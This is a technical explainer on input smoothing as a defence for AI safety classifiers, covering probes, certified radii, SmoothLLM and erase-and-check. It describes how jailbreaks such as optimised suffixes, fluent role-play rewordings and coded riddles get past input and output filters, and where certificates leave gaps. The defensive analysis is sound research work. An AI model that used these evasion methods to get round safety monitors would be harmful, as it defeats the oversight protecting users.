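# Input smoothing as a defence for AI safety classifiers

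## Safety classifiers, adversarial inputs and what smoothing means

Input smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool by running it on many randomly altered copies of an input and averaging the results to reach a decision. Researchers developed the method for image recognition around 2019, under the name randomized smoothing, because changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could change a neural network's answer. Several groups have since applied it to safety classifiers, the models that screen requests to an AI system and its responses. Smoothing is harder to apply to text than to photographs. A dog is still recognizable in a photograph with some added grain, but one or two words can make a request harmful, and random noise may alter those words.

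### From a prompt to a score

A safety classifier (also called a guard model or safety filter) reads a piece of content and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies place classifiers at several points around the main model. An input classifier reads the user's prompt first, so the main model never processes a blocked request. An output classifier reads the main model's answer to catch harmful replies to innocent-looking requests (*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA).

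Attackers have exploited the fact that input and output classifiers work separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid. The model answers in the same code, so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that sees nothing else. Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes.

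A classifier can also use a model's internal vectors. Given the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi?", the system splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a vector, called the token embedding, in a table. Every later layer computes a new vector for each token and mixes in information from the tokens before it, so halfway through the network the vector at "wifi" also depends on "neighbour's". These later vectors are called hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads them.

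The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe takes the activation x_j of each of the n tokens at one middle layer, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

s = (1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j

The probe then adds a constant, maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. The system intervenes if the score is above the threshold. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. The Google DeepMind team's findings fed into probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to a larger classifier. A separate guard model follows the same steps from string to score, but uses its own layers. Either kind of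 classifier is a monitor when it runs alongside an AI system and checks the system's text or internal state.

### What an attacker can change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err while the input keeps its harmful purpose. If the changed input gets a model to do something its safety training or filters should prevent, it is a jailbreak. Researchers study quite different kinds of changes and count them in different units.

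| Change | Unit of size | Can a user of a chat system make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | Characters | Yes |
| Appended suffix | Tokens added | Yes |
| Altered image | Euclidean length of the change in pixel values | Yes, where the system accepts images |
| Shifted embedding or activation | Euclidean length of the shift | Only indirectly, by choosing other text |
| Fluent rewording | No natural unit | Yes |

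A suffix attack appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a program has optimised to stop the model from refusing. Fluent jailbreaks use readable text and work through its meaning, by putting the request into a story, a role or a professional pretext. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a standard example of each: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for tokens, and PAIR, a semantic attack.

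Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that changing an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.0 can turn one black pixel white or shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The first change would show as a speck, and the second would probably go unnoticed.

Much of the theory concerns small changes to vectors, but a chat user can only type text, which the model converts to embeddings by table lookup. The user can produce only the embeddings of real tokens, and swapping one token for another moves the vector by the full distance between two table entries. Only someone with access to the model's internals can change an embedding or an activation by an arbitrarily small amount. A proof that small changes do no harm therefore covers an attack that most attackers cannot carry out, and it protects against typed attacks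 only insofar as they happen to produce small shifts.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Let f be the base classifier, the original one, and let it return 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, who work on filters that read text and images together, define the smoothed classifier as

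g(x) = E[f(z)], where z is a random noisy copy of x.

g(x) is the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the input unsafe. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it by running the classifier on N noisy copies and taking the share labelled unsafe. The filter flags the input if g(x) exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 1/2 this is a majority vote, which is how Cohen and colleagues define smoothing for two classes. Safety filters can use other thresholds. Delattre and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so roughly one unsafe label in 22,000 noisy copies is enough to flag the input.

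The noise can enter at any stage from prompt to score. In text, a program replaces or masks each token with some probability β, the corruption rate, or scrambles a share of the characters. In an image, it adds a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value. The same Gaussian noise can be added to token embeddings and hidden activations, since both are lists of numbers. Averaging over noise takes less compute when the noise enters late, because only the layers after that point have to run again for each copy. If the noise enters just before a linear probe at the end, each copy takes almost no extra compute.

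Smoothing as defined above averages verdicts, but *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the features that an image encoder computes from the noisy copies and passes the averaged vector to the next stage. Its guarantee therefore limits how far an attack can turn that vector away from its clean direction. A guarantee about the verdict requires a further argument.

Cleaning differs from smoothing, though the two often appear in the same system. A classifier trained only on clean inputs tends to do badly on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the base classifier on noisy images. The alternative is a denoiser, a second model that tries to restore each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) applies this idea to prompts by disturbing the text and repairing it before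 judging it. A denoiser can also run once, without added noise or averaging, but then the smoothing proofs don't apply.

Anthropic's probes use "logit smoothing", which is different from input smoothing. It reduces stray spikes in the probe's score by averaging the raw scores over neighbouring tokens of a single, unaltered text, without making noisy copies.

### Two spikes on a line

A one-dimensional example shows what averaging does. All possible inputs lie on a line, and the base classifier labels them unsafe except in a short interval from −R to R, which it labels safe. If every input in and around that interval is in fact harmful, the interval is a small region of error of the kind that a successful attacker finds by searching.

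If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the point in the middle of the pocket, the noisy copy stays inside with probability 2Φ(R/σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. When σ is half of R, 95% of the copies stay inside, so the majority vote is still "safe" and the pocket remains. When σ equals R, 68% stay inside. When σ is twice R, only 38% do, so the majority vote becomes "unsafe" and the pocket disappears. Cohen and colleagues describe this effect as large random perturbations that "drown out" small adversarial ones.

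The arithmetic is the same if the labels are swapped, so that a narrow unsafe interval lies within a safe neighbourhood. A correctly recognised harmful request can lie in such an interval when it differs from thousands of innocent ones by a single detail, such as a quantity or the name of a reagent. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) derives the noise level at which such an interval vanishes for any class. With two classes and a majority vote, that level is σ ≈ 1.48R, and smaller amounts of noise also shrink the interval from its edges.

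Real inputs have many more dimensions, so a pocket vanishes at a smaller σ. According to a bound in the same paper, smoothing with two classes removes a ball-shaped pocket of radius R in d dimensions by the time σ exceeds R·√(2/d). For a vector of 4,000 coordinates, that is about 2% of R, because the tiny noise on each coordinate adds up over all of them.

Lowering the threshold τ can break the symmetry between pockets of "safe" and "unsafe". On the line, when τ drops from one half to one tenth, the pocket of "safe" vanishes at σ ≈ 0.6R, while the pocket of "unsafe" remains until σ ≈ 8R. The lower threshold also causes false alarms around the "unsafe" pocket. With σ equal to R, the flagged stretch grows from R to about 2.3R on either side of the centre, and every harmless input in the added strips is wrongly flagged.

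Smoothing helps to the extent that attacks occupy smaller regions of the input space than the real signs of harm do. This is a reasonable assumption for images of dogs and cars. It is much less clear for safety filters, because Delattre and colleagues observe that changing one or two tokens of an unsafe prompt is often enough to change the decision.

### How to measure whether it works

The detection rate is the share of unsafe inputs that a classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that it flags by mistake. Artificial Analysis reports the detection rate as recall, and reports specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate tends to raise the false alarm rate too, and small differences in the false alarm rate matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's earlier system, reports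 extra refusals on 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of live traffic. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 3,800 extra refusals under the earlier system and 500 flags under the later one. Neither figure separates mistaken flags from justified ones, so both are better read as upper limits on the false alarm rate.

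Smoothed accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. It shows how much the noise harms ordinary performance, but it doesn't separate harmful inputs that the classifier misses from harmless ones that it flags. About 7% of ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, is toxic, so a filter would still score about 93% if the noise made it label every prompt "safe".

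The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts an attempt as successful when a judge model, with a check for telltale phrases, classifies the target model's response as compliant. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the answer must meet at least half as many points of a grading rubric as an answer from a model without safeguards. Because definitions differ in this way, rates from different papers are rarely comparable. The attack success rate is also not simply 100% minus the detection rate, because an attack that gets past the filter can still fail if the main model refuses or gives a useless answer.

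Certified accuracy is a measure for smoothing and related defences. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the smoothed classifier's decision on a given input. The largest budget it covers is the certified radius, which is calculated from the vote with a short formula. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached a smoothed accuracy of 57% with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. For prompts, the radius is usually a number of tokens. A filter that labelled everything unsafe would have excellent certified accuracy on harmful prompts, because it would give every noisy copy the same label, so certified accuracy means little without a false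 alarm rate.

A low attack success rate is evidence of empirical robustness, meaning that particular attackers, using a particular amount of effort, mostly failed. Cohen and colleagues turned to certificates because stronger attackers had broken many defences that did well in earlier empirical tests. A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, including attacks not yet invented. Because the vote rests on random samples, the certificate usually comes with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

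A smoothing certificate guarantees nothing about changes to the input that exceed its budget. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives this warning in its title. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, makes the point for text. Some certificates assume that the attack sits in a short suffix, or that changing a few characters destroys it, and where that is false the system is only as safe as the unprotected model. A fluent jailbreak can differ from the plain request in nearly every token, which is more than any token certificate has covered so far.

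## How averaging over noisy copies yields a guarantee

The guarantee works because an attacker can change the input but not the noise added to it. Take a harmful input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of x unsafe. An attacker adds a change δ of Euclidean length d, so the filter draws its noisy copies around x + δ instead. If d is small compared with the noise level σ, the two distributions of copies largely overlap. Most copies of the attacked input could equally have come from the original, and the base classifier gives a copy the same label whichever input it came from. The share of unsafe labels can therefore fall only a limited amount below p, and Cohen and colleagues calculated the exact limit.

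### The worst classifier that fits the vote

Nobody can map the decision regions of a large neural network, so the proof uses only p, the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier labels unsafe. Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier with the same p and look for the one that labels the smallest share of noisy copies of x + δ unsafe. If even that classifier labels most of them unsafe, the real one does too.

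To find it, compare how densely the two clouds cover each point z. For Gaussian noise the likelihood ratio is

(density around x + δ) / (density around x) = exp((2δ·(z − x) − d²) / 2σ²)

A point with a low ratio is common among copies of the original and rare among copies of the attacked input. The worst classifier labels the points with the lowest ratios "unsafe" until they make up a share p of the original cloud. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Any other classifier with the same share p moves some "unsafe" labels from low-ratio points to higher-ratio points that are equally probable around x. The new points are more probable around x + δ than the ones they replace, so the unsafe share there cannot fall.

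The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The low-ratio points therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, the side facing away from the attack. That reduces the problem to one dimension. Let u be a copy's distance from x along the attack direction. Around x, u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary has to stand at σΦ⁻¹(p) to have a share p behind it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Around x + δ the mean of u is d, and the share behind the same boundary is

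Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This is above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p), which gives the certified radius for a majority vote.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the radius is about 0.82. An attack of length 0.5 could at worst reduce the unsafe share from 95% to 74%. An attack of length 1.0 could reduce it to 36%, which would change the majority vote to safe.

The formula contains no term for the network's size, architecture or training, so it applies to networks far too large for other kinds of proof. No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because for any change longer than the radius, the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and mislabels the attacked input. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for the same procedure, but with smaller radii. A real network is usually not the worst case, so its smoothed version may withstand larger changes than the certificate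 covers.

Linear classifiers are the exception, because their boundary is already flat. Cohen and colleagues show that Gaussian smoothing with a majority vote does not change any of a linear classifier's labels, and that the certified radius equals the input's distance from the boundary. So adding Gaussian noise to a linear probe's input activations and taking a majority vote does not make the probe more robust.

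### Estimating the vote from a finite number of copies

Cohen and colleagues estimate p in two steps. They first classify 100 noisy copies to find the most common label, then classify 100,000 new copies to measure that label's share. The second batch has to be new because the label was chosen for being the most common in the first, so its share there tends to be higher than p.

If k of N copies get the winning label, the true p may still be lower than k/N. The procedure therefore uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the smallest p at which a count of k or more is not too improbable at the chosen error rate. The radius never shrinks as p rises, so a bound that is too low only makes the certified radius too small. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. In the example with σ = 0.5, a count of 95 out of 100 gives a lower bound of 0.887 at the two-sided 5% level, which reduces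 the radius from 0.82 to 0.61. With 950 out of 1,000, the radius is about 0.76.

The bound is simplest to compute when the vote is unanimous. All N copies agree with probability p^N, and a two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% on each side, so the lower bound is the p that solves p^N = 0.025. This gives 0.478 for five copies and 0.541 for six. A certificate requires a bound above 0.5, so, as *Breaking the Assumptions* points out, a majority vote among fewer than six copies cannot certify anything at this level, however good the base classifier is. The defences tested in that audit used seven or ten copies. With seven, a single dissenting copy rules out a certificate. With ten, a certificate is possible with one dissenting copy (the bound is 0.555) but not with two (0.444).

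| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.478 | None |
| 6 | 0.541 | 0.10σ |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.50σ |
| 100 | 0.964 | 1.80σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9963 | 2.68σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99996 | 3.96σ |

Certifying large radii takes a lot of computation, because going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 adds less than 1.3σ to the radius even when every copy gets the same label. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. Labelling a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

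The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle when a large model has to write an answer for every copy. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the image in a prompt, collect the model's answer to each copy, and have a second model judge each answer harmful or harmless. They argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with little loss. The arithmetic above supports their claim for moderate votes, since using a thousand copies at p = 0.95 reduces the radius by only about 8%, but not for large radii, because a thousand copies can't certify more than 2.68σ at this confidence level.

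Seferis and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the judge. They show that the usual lower bound remains valid if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose a judge labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If it labels 60% of all answers as harmless, only 43% are, so most of the answers are harmful.

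### Lowering the threshold

If a filter uses a threshold τ below one half, an attack has to push the unsafe share all the way down to τ. Solving Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) > τ for d gives

radius = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Delattre and colleagues certify only "unsafe" verdicts in this way, because an attacker must turn "unsafe" into "safe" to get past a filter. For a majority vote, τ is one half and the second term is zero. Lowering τ to 4.6×10⁻⁵ makes Φ⁻¹(τ) about −3.91 and raises the radius in the example from 0.82 to about 2.8.

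Nearly 2.0 of that 2.8 comes from the threshold, regardless of the base classifier. If the base classifier recognises a harmful input in only 1% of noisy copies, the input still gets a radius of 0.79, almost as large as the radius a majority vote gives an input recognised in 95% of them. A large certified radius at a low threshold is therefore weak evidence that the classifier copes well with noise.

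The drawback is more false alarms on harmless inputs. The smoothed filter passes a benign input only if the base classifier flags fewer than about 1 in 22,000 of its noisy copies as unsafe. Suppose the base classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand noisy copies of an ordinary question, which would be a very good rate for most classifiers. The smoothed filter still flags the question, and with σ = 0.5 the formula guarantees that it will also flag every input within a radius of 0.41.

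Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this threshold, 4.6×10⁻⁵, for text in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They calibrated it on benign prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chat models, and caution that this calibration does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate on other prompts. Without such an estimate, it is hard to judge how useful a filter with this threshold would be.

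A low threshold also makes every decision slower. A filter has to run about 100,000 copies without a single "unsafe" label to establish with 99% confidence that a prompt's unsafe share is below 1 in 22,000. A faster filter might run 1,000 copies and flag the prompt if any were labelled unsafe. If an attack had reduced the unsafe share to 1 in 10,000, that filter would miss it about 90% of the time. The attack would still count as caught under the certificate, because the certificate applies to the exact average rather than an estimate from a small sample.

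### Ties, and why text needs another calculation

The Gaussian formula doesn't apply to noise on tokens. Suppose a program masks each token of a prompt independently with probability β, the corruption rate, and an attacker has replaced d of the tokens. The mask hides all d of those positions in a share β^d of the noisy copies. Each such copy is equally probable with and without the attack, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Every other noisy copy of the original prompt shows at least one original token that the attacker replaced, so the attacked prompt can never produce it and its ratio is 0.

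Every noisy copy therefore has the same ratio as many others. The Gaussian proof put the "unsafe" labels on all points below some ratio, chosen so that their total probability was p. Here the low-ratio group has probability 1 − β^d and the two groups together have probability 1. Since p usually equals neither, the worst case has to label only part of a tied group "unsafe".

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* by sorting the possible copies into regions of equal ratio, filling the regions in order, and taking a fraction of the last one. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem, a textbook problem in which one packs a bag with goods that can be cut. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt. The bag must hold a total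 weight of p, and the items in it should have the lowest possible total probability under the attacked prompt. One therefore starts with the items that have the lowest attacked-prompt probability per unit of weight and cuts the last one to fit. The packed items' total probability under the attacked prompt is the smallest unsafe share that an attack could produce. For Gaussian noise, the same method gives the formula derived above, and no item needs to be cut because ties have probability zero.

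For masking, the items with ratio 0 are free and have a total weight of 1 − β^d. If p is no larger than that, the bag fills up at no cost and there is no guarantee. Otherwise the rest has to come from the items with ratio 1, at full cost, and

worst-case unsafe share = p − (1 − β^d)

With p = 0.95 and a quarter of the tokens masked, replacing one token can reduce the unsafe share to 0.20, replacing two can reduce it to 0.0125, and replacing three can reduce it to zero. A majority vote doesn't certify the result against even one replacement, whereas the threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵ certifies it against up to two.

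Even if a detector flags every noisy copy (p = 1), its worst case is β^d, so no detector can be certified against d replaced tokens unless β^d is above τ. Under a majority vote, certifying against even one replaced token requires masking more than half of the prompt, and masking 90% of it certifies against at most 6. With τ at 4.6×10⁻⁵, the limit is 4 tokens when β is 0.1, 7 when it is 0.25 and 14 when it is 0.5.

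The measured results come close to these limits. Chen and colleagues turned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, into a safety detector by changing its system prompt. They certified it on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, padding each request to leave room for a suffix. The average certified radius was 3.87 tokens at β = 0.1, 6.57 at 0.25 and 12.35 at 0.5. These radii were mostly determined in advance by the choice of β and τ, and depended little on the quality of the detector. When the researchers raised τ to 0.1 or 0.5 in tests with noise over the whole prompt, the average radius fell to zero. This follows from the formula, because at β = 0.1 replacing a single token can lower the unsafe share by 0.9.

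The noise can also replace each affected token with a random one from the vocabulary. The likelihood ratio then takes more than two values, but it still depends only on how many positions differ. Lee and colleagues use this symmetry to precompute the smallest p that certifies each radius, so certifying an input only requires a comparison with a stored list. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p and at ordinary corruption rates, random replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows, and it is already small for real vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of tokens.

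If the base classifier outputs only 0 or 1, no item can be split, and the resulting 0–1 knapsack problem can give a slightly better guarantee. Solving it can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in all their experiments.

### Correctness, budgets and inputs beyond them

None of these derivations uses the true label of the input. If the base classifier labels 99% of a harmful image's noisy copies as safe, a majority vote certifies that wrong label within a radius of 2.33σ.

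A larger radius can be a sign of error. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. A request that needs both a harmful action and a target has K = 2, and replacing both tokens can make it harmless. A certificate that covered two replacements would guarantee that the filter flags the harmless version too. The largest desirable radius is therefore K − 1, which averages 2.12 on their AdvBench requests, according to the researchers' annotation. Their best token-level result for noise over the whole prompt, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector, is an average radius of 2.02, so there is little room to increase the radius on these short requests without also flagging harmless versions.

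With masking, a detector that depends on those K tokens can't be certified beyond d = K − 1. If it stops flagging the request when all K are hidden, p is at most 1 − β^K, so the worst-case share is at most β^d − β^K, which is above zero only when d is smaller than K. A detector certified for a larger d must be reacting to something other than the harmful content.

Attackers may also make changes that the budget doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues' token certificates cover only substitutions, not insertions or deletions. Adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison may count nearly the whole prompt as changed. The radii from the padded test apply only to replacements within the padded region, not to a suffix of arbitrary length. Each certificate also has a 1% chance of being wrong. The researchers didn't correct for testing 50 prompts,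 so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 39%.

Researchers compute a certificate from a plain harmful request. It guarantees that the smoothed filter will flag every version of that request within the budget, but it guarantees nothing about versions outside the budget. In use, the filter receives only the disguised version. When it labels a prompt safe, nobody can tell from a certificate for another request whether the prompt is harmless or is a harmful request that someone has changed by more than the budget.

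## Noise in the text itself: changed characters, masked tokens and erased tokens

Certificates for masked tokens hold against every replacement within the budget, but the radii are small and a filter may need 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. Two defences from 2023 need far fewer copies because they make assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM assumes that the attack stops working when a few of its characters change. Erase-and-check assumes that the attacker has added text to a harmful request without changing the request.

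### Garbled copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the finding that GCG suffixes stop working when a small share of their characters is changed. Unchanged, the suffixes got a harmful answer from Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, in 98% of attempts and from Meta's Llama 2 in 51%. When the researchers inserted random characters into a suffix, or overwrote a stretch of it, the success rate fell below 1% once the change reached 10% of the suffix's length. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, and most strings very similar to that suffix don't work.

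SmoothLLM is a wrapper around a chat model. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and alters q% of the characters in each. The changes are spread over the whole prompt because the wrapper cannot detect whether there is a suffix or where one begins. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be another model or a simple search for telltale phrases, labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The vote is "jailbreak" if more than half of the answers are labelled jailbreaks, and "no jailbreak" otherwise. The wrapper then returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

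The researchers tried three kinds of noise. This is what 10% of each might do to a harmless question:

| Noise | A noisy copy of "Which river runs through Vienna?" |
|---|---|
| Insert: add a random character after each chosen one | Whic%h river runQs through V7ienna? |
| Swap: replace each chosen character | Whicy river ru;s through ViGnna? |
| Patch: replace a run of neighbouring characters | Which river run$kQhrough Vienna? |

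With swap noise and more than six copies, the success rate of GCG fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies, at 10% swap noise, reduced the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. A tie counts as "no jailbreak", so with two copies the attack has to work on both.

Patch noise did worse. With two copies, GCG still succeeded in 39.8% of attempts against Vicuna. One reason is that a patch can miss the suffix. The average attacked prompt for Vicuna had 179 characters, and the last 106 were the suffix, so about a third of 17-character patches would fall entirely within the request. SmoothLLM also reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

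Some of the measurements depend on the judge. With four copies or fewer, 20% noise sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than lighter noise. The model often responded to these badly garbled prompts by saying that they were a string of unrelated words and symbols, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

When most answers are jailbreaks, the procedure returns one of them, even though the judge has labelled it harmful. A system with a reliable judge could instead check a single answer to the original prompt and block it if it is harmful, which would take about a tenth of the computation of a ten-copy vote.

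### The cost to ordinary users

A model behind SmoothLLM answers a garbled version of every user's question. At 10% swap noise, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one wrong character, and at 5%, more than two in ten do. Patch noise leaves most words intact, which probably explains why it tended to do the least damage for a given amount of noise.

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 5% noise and twenty copies lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Each question offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the noise removed between a fifth and a quarter of the models' margin over guessing. On an instruction-following test, performance fell roughly linearly as q rose.

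Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this loss of performance. The vote is "jailbreak" only if all N answers are jailbreaks; otherwise, the model answers the unaltered prompt. They report that performance on the instruction test then matched the unprotected model's, with similar robustness against GCG and PAIR. The rule as printed can't give that robustness, because if the noise stops the attack suffix from working in even one copy, the vote is "no jailbreak" and the model answers the prompt with the suffix intact. The robustness figures must therefore come from a different rule or contain an error.

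### k-instability and the vote formula

Robey and colleagues calculate how often SmoothLLM's vote defeats an attack of a given fragility. They call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters are changed and works whenever fewer are.

Let α be the probability that one noisy copy stops the attack. For swap noise, suppose the prompt has m characters and the program picks M of them to replace. Because it never picks the same character twice, the number of picks that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution. Then α is the probability that at least k suffix characters change, with a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character.

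The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies defuse the attack. Each copy does so independently with probability α, so

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The formula gives these success rates:

| α | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 15% | 5% |
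| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

If one copy defuses the attack with probability α = 0.8, a vote over ten copies defuses it about 99% of the time. At α = 0.3 the vote succeeds only about 15% of the time, and adding copies lowers that figure, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The tie rule also matters a lot when α is low. These figures count a 5–5 split in the defender's favour, and if it counted in the attacker's favour, the 15% would drop to about 5%.

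α itself can change abruptly with the amount of noise. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose the suffix is 8-unstable and the alphabet has 100 characters, as in the experiments. At 5% noise the program replaces eight characters, all eight would have to land in the suffix, and α is below 0.01. Ten copies then almost never stop the attack. At 10% noise the program replaces sixteen characters, α rises to 0.78, and ten copies succeed about 99% of the time. An operator would have to know k to choose between these settings, and the prompt doesn't reveal it.

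This guarantee is much weaker than the certificates for masked tokens, because the formula holds only for suffixes with a particular k, and an attacker can look for a suffix with a larger k. If k is larger than the number of characters the program replaces, α is zero.

### When fragile attacks sometimes survive

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested whether real attacks have a sharp breaking point. The researchers took 500 malicious prompts, attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with GCG and PAIR, and measured how often the attacks still worked after various numbers of character changes. The success rate fell gradually. For GCG against Llama 2 with swap noise, the fitted curve was

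success rate after k changes = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 4% of attacks still worked after six changes. For patch noise the curve was 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, which gives about 13% after six changes and 10% after ten. Each curve also has a constant term, so according to the fit some attacks survive however many characters change, about 1% with swaps and 4% with patches.

The paper therefore replaces k-instability with a looser condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, given that at least k of its characters have changed, it works with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy defuses the attack is then at least

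α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k of the replaced characters lie in the suffix)

and the vote formula stays the same. Setting ε to zero gives back the original assumption, apart from the small correction for replacements that change nothing.

In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps falls below 5% at k = 5.49, so the organisation sets k to 6. For prompts of 240 characters, suffixes of 100 and 10% noise, the paper recommends ten copies, but by its own bound two would succeed more than 99% of the time. The program replaces 24 characters, and at least six land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93.

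That conclusion is too optimistic, because the calculation treats an average over many prompts as a property of each one. A measured success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix still works after one garbling in twenty, in which case voting over ten copies stops almost all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty works after nearly any garbling while the others always fail. Extra copies don't help against those few suffixes, because they still work on most copies, so the defence would stop about 95% of attacks however many copies it used. The constant term in the fitted curves is compatible with this second case. Telling the two cases apart would require garbling each suffix many times and reporting how much the success rate varies between suffixes, as well as the average.

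According to the paper, its curves may not apply to other attacks or larger models. PAIR already needed a higher k than GCG for the same ε.

### Erasing the end of the prompt

SmoothLLM acts on the main model's answers, while erase-and-check protects a safety filter directly. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt.

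The proof takes two lines:

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends a suffix of l tokens, where l is at most d. Erasing the last l tokens leaves exactly P, so the filter flags that version and the procedure flags the attacked prompt.

The argument doesn't rely on random noise or on assumptions about how the suffix was found or how fragile it is. Certified accuracy is also easy to measure, because it only requires running the filter on plain harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to label prompts as harmful or not, and it flagged 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench. Erase-and-check is therefore certain to catch at least 92% of those requests on average, whatever suffix of up to d tokens is added. Llama 2's verdicts varied from run to run, so the researchers estimated the 92% from 60,000 verdicts.

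With d = 20, the procedure labelled 94% of safe prompts correctly. The certified detection rate doesn't fall as d grows, so the only drawbacks of a larger d are more false alarms and more computation.

For a filter whose verdicts don't vary, a larger d can only add false alarms, because a flag on one version settles the matter and no later version can cancel it. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt independently with probability a, the false alarm rate would be

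1 − (1 − a)^(d+1)

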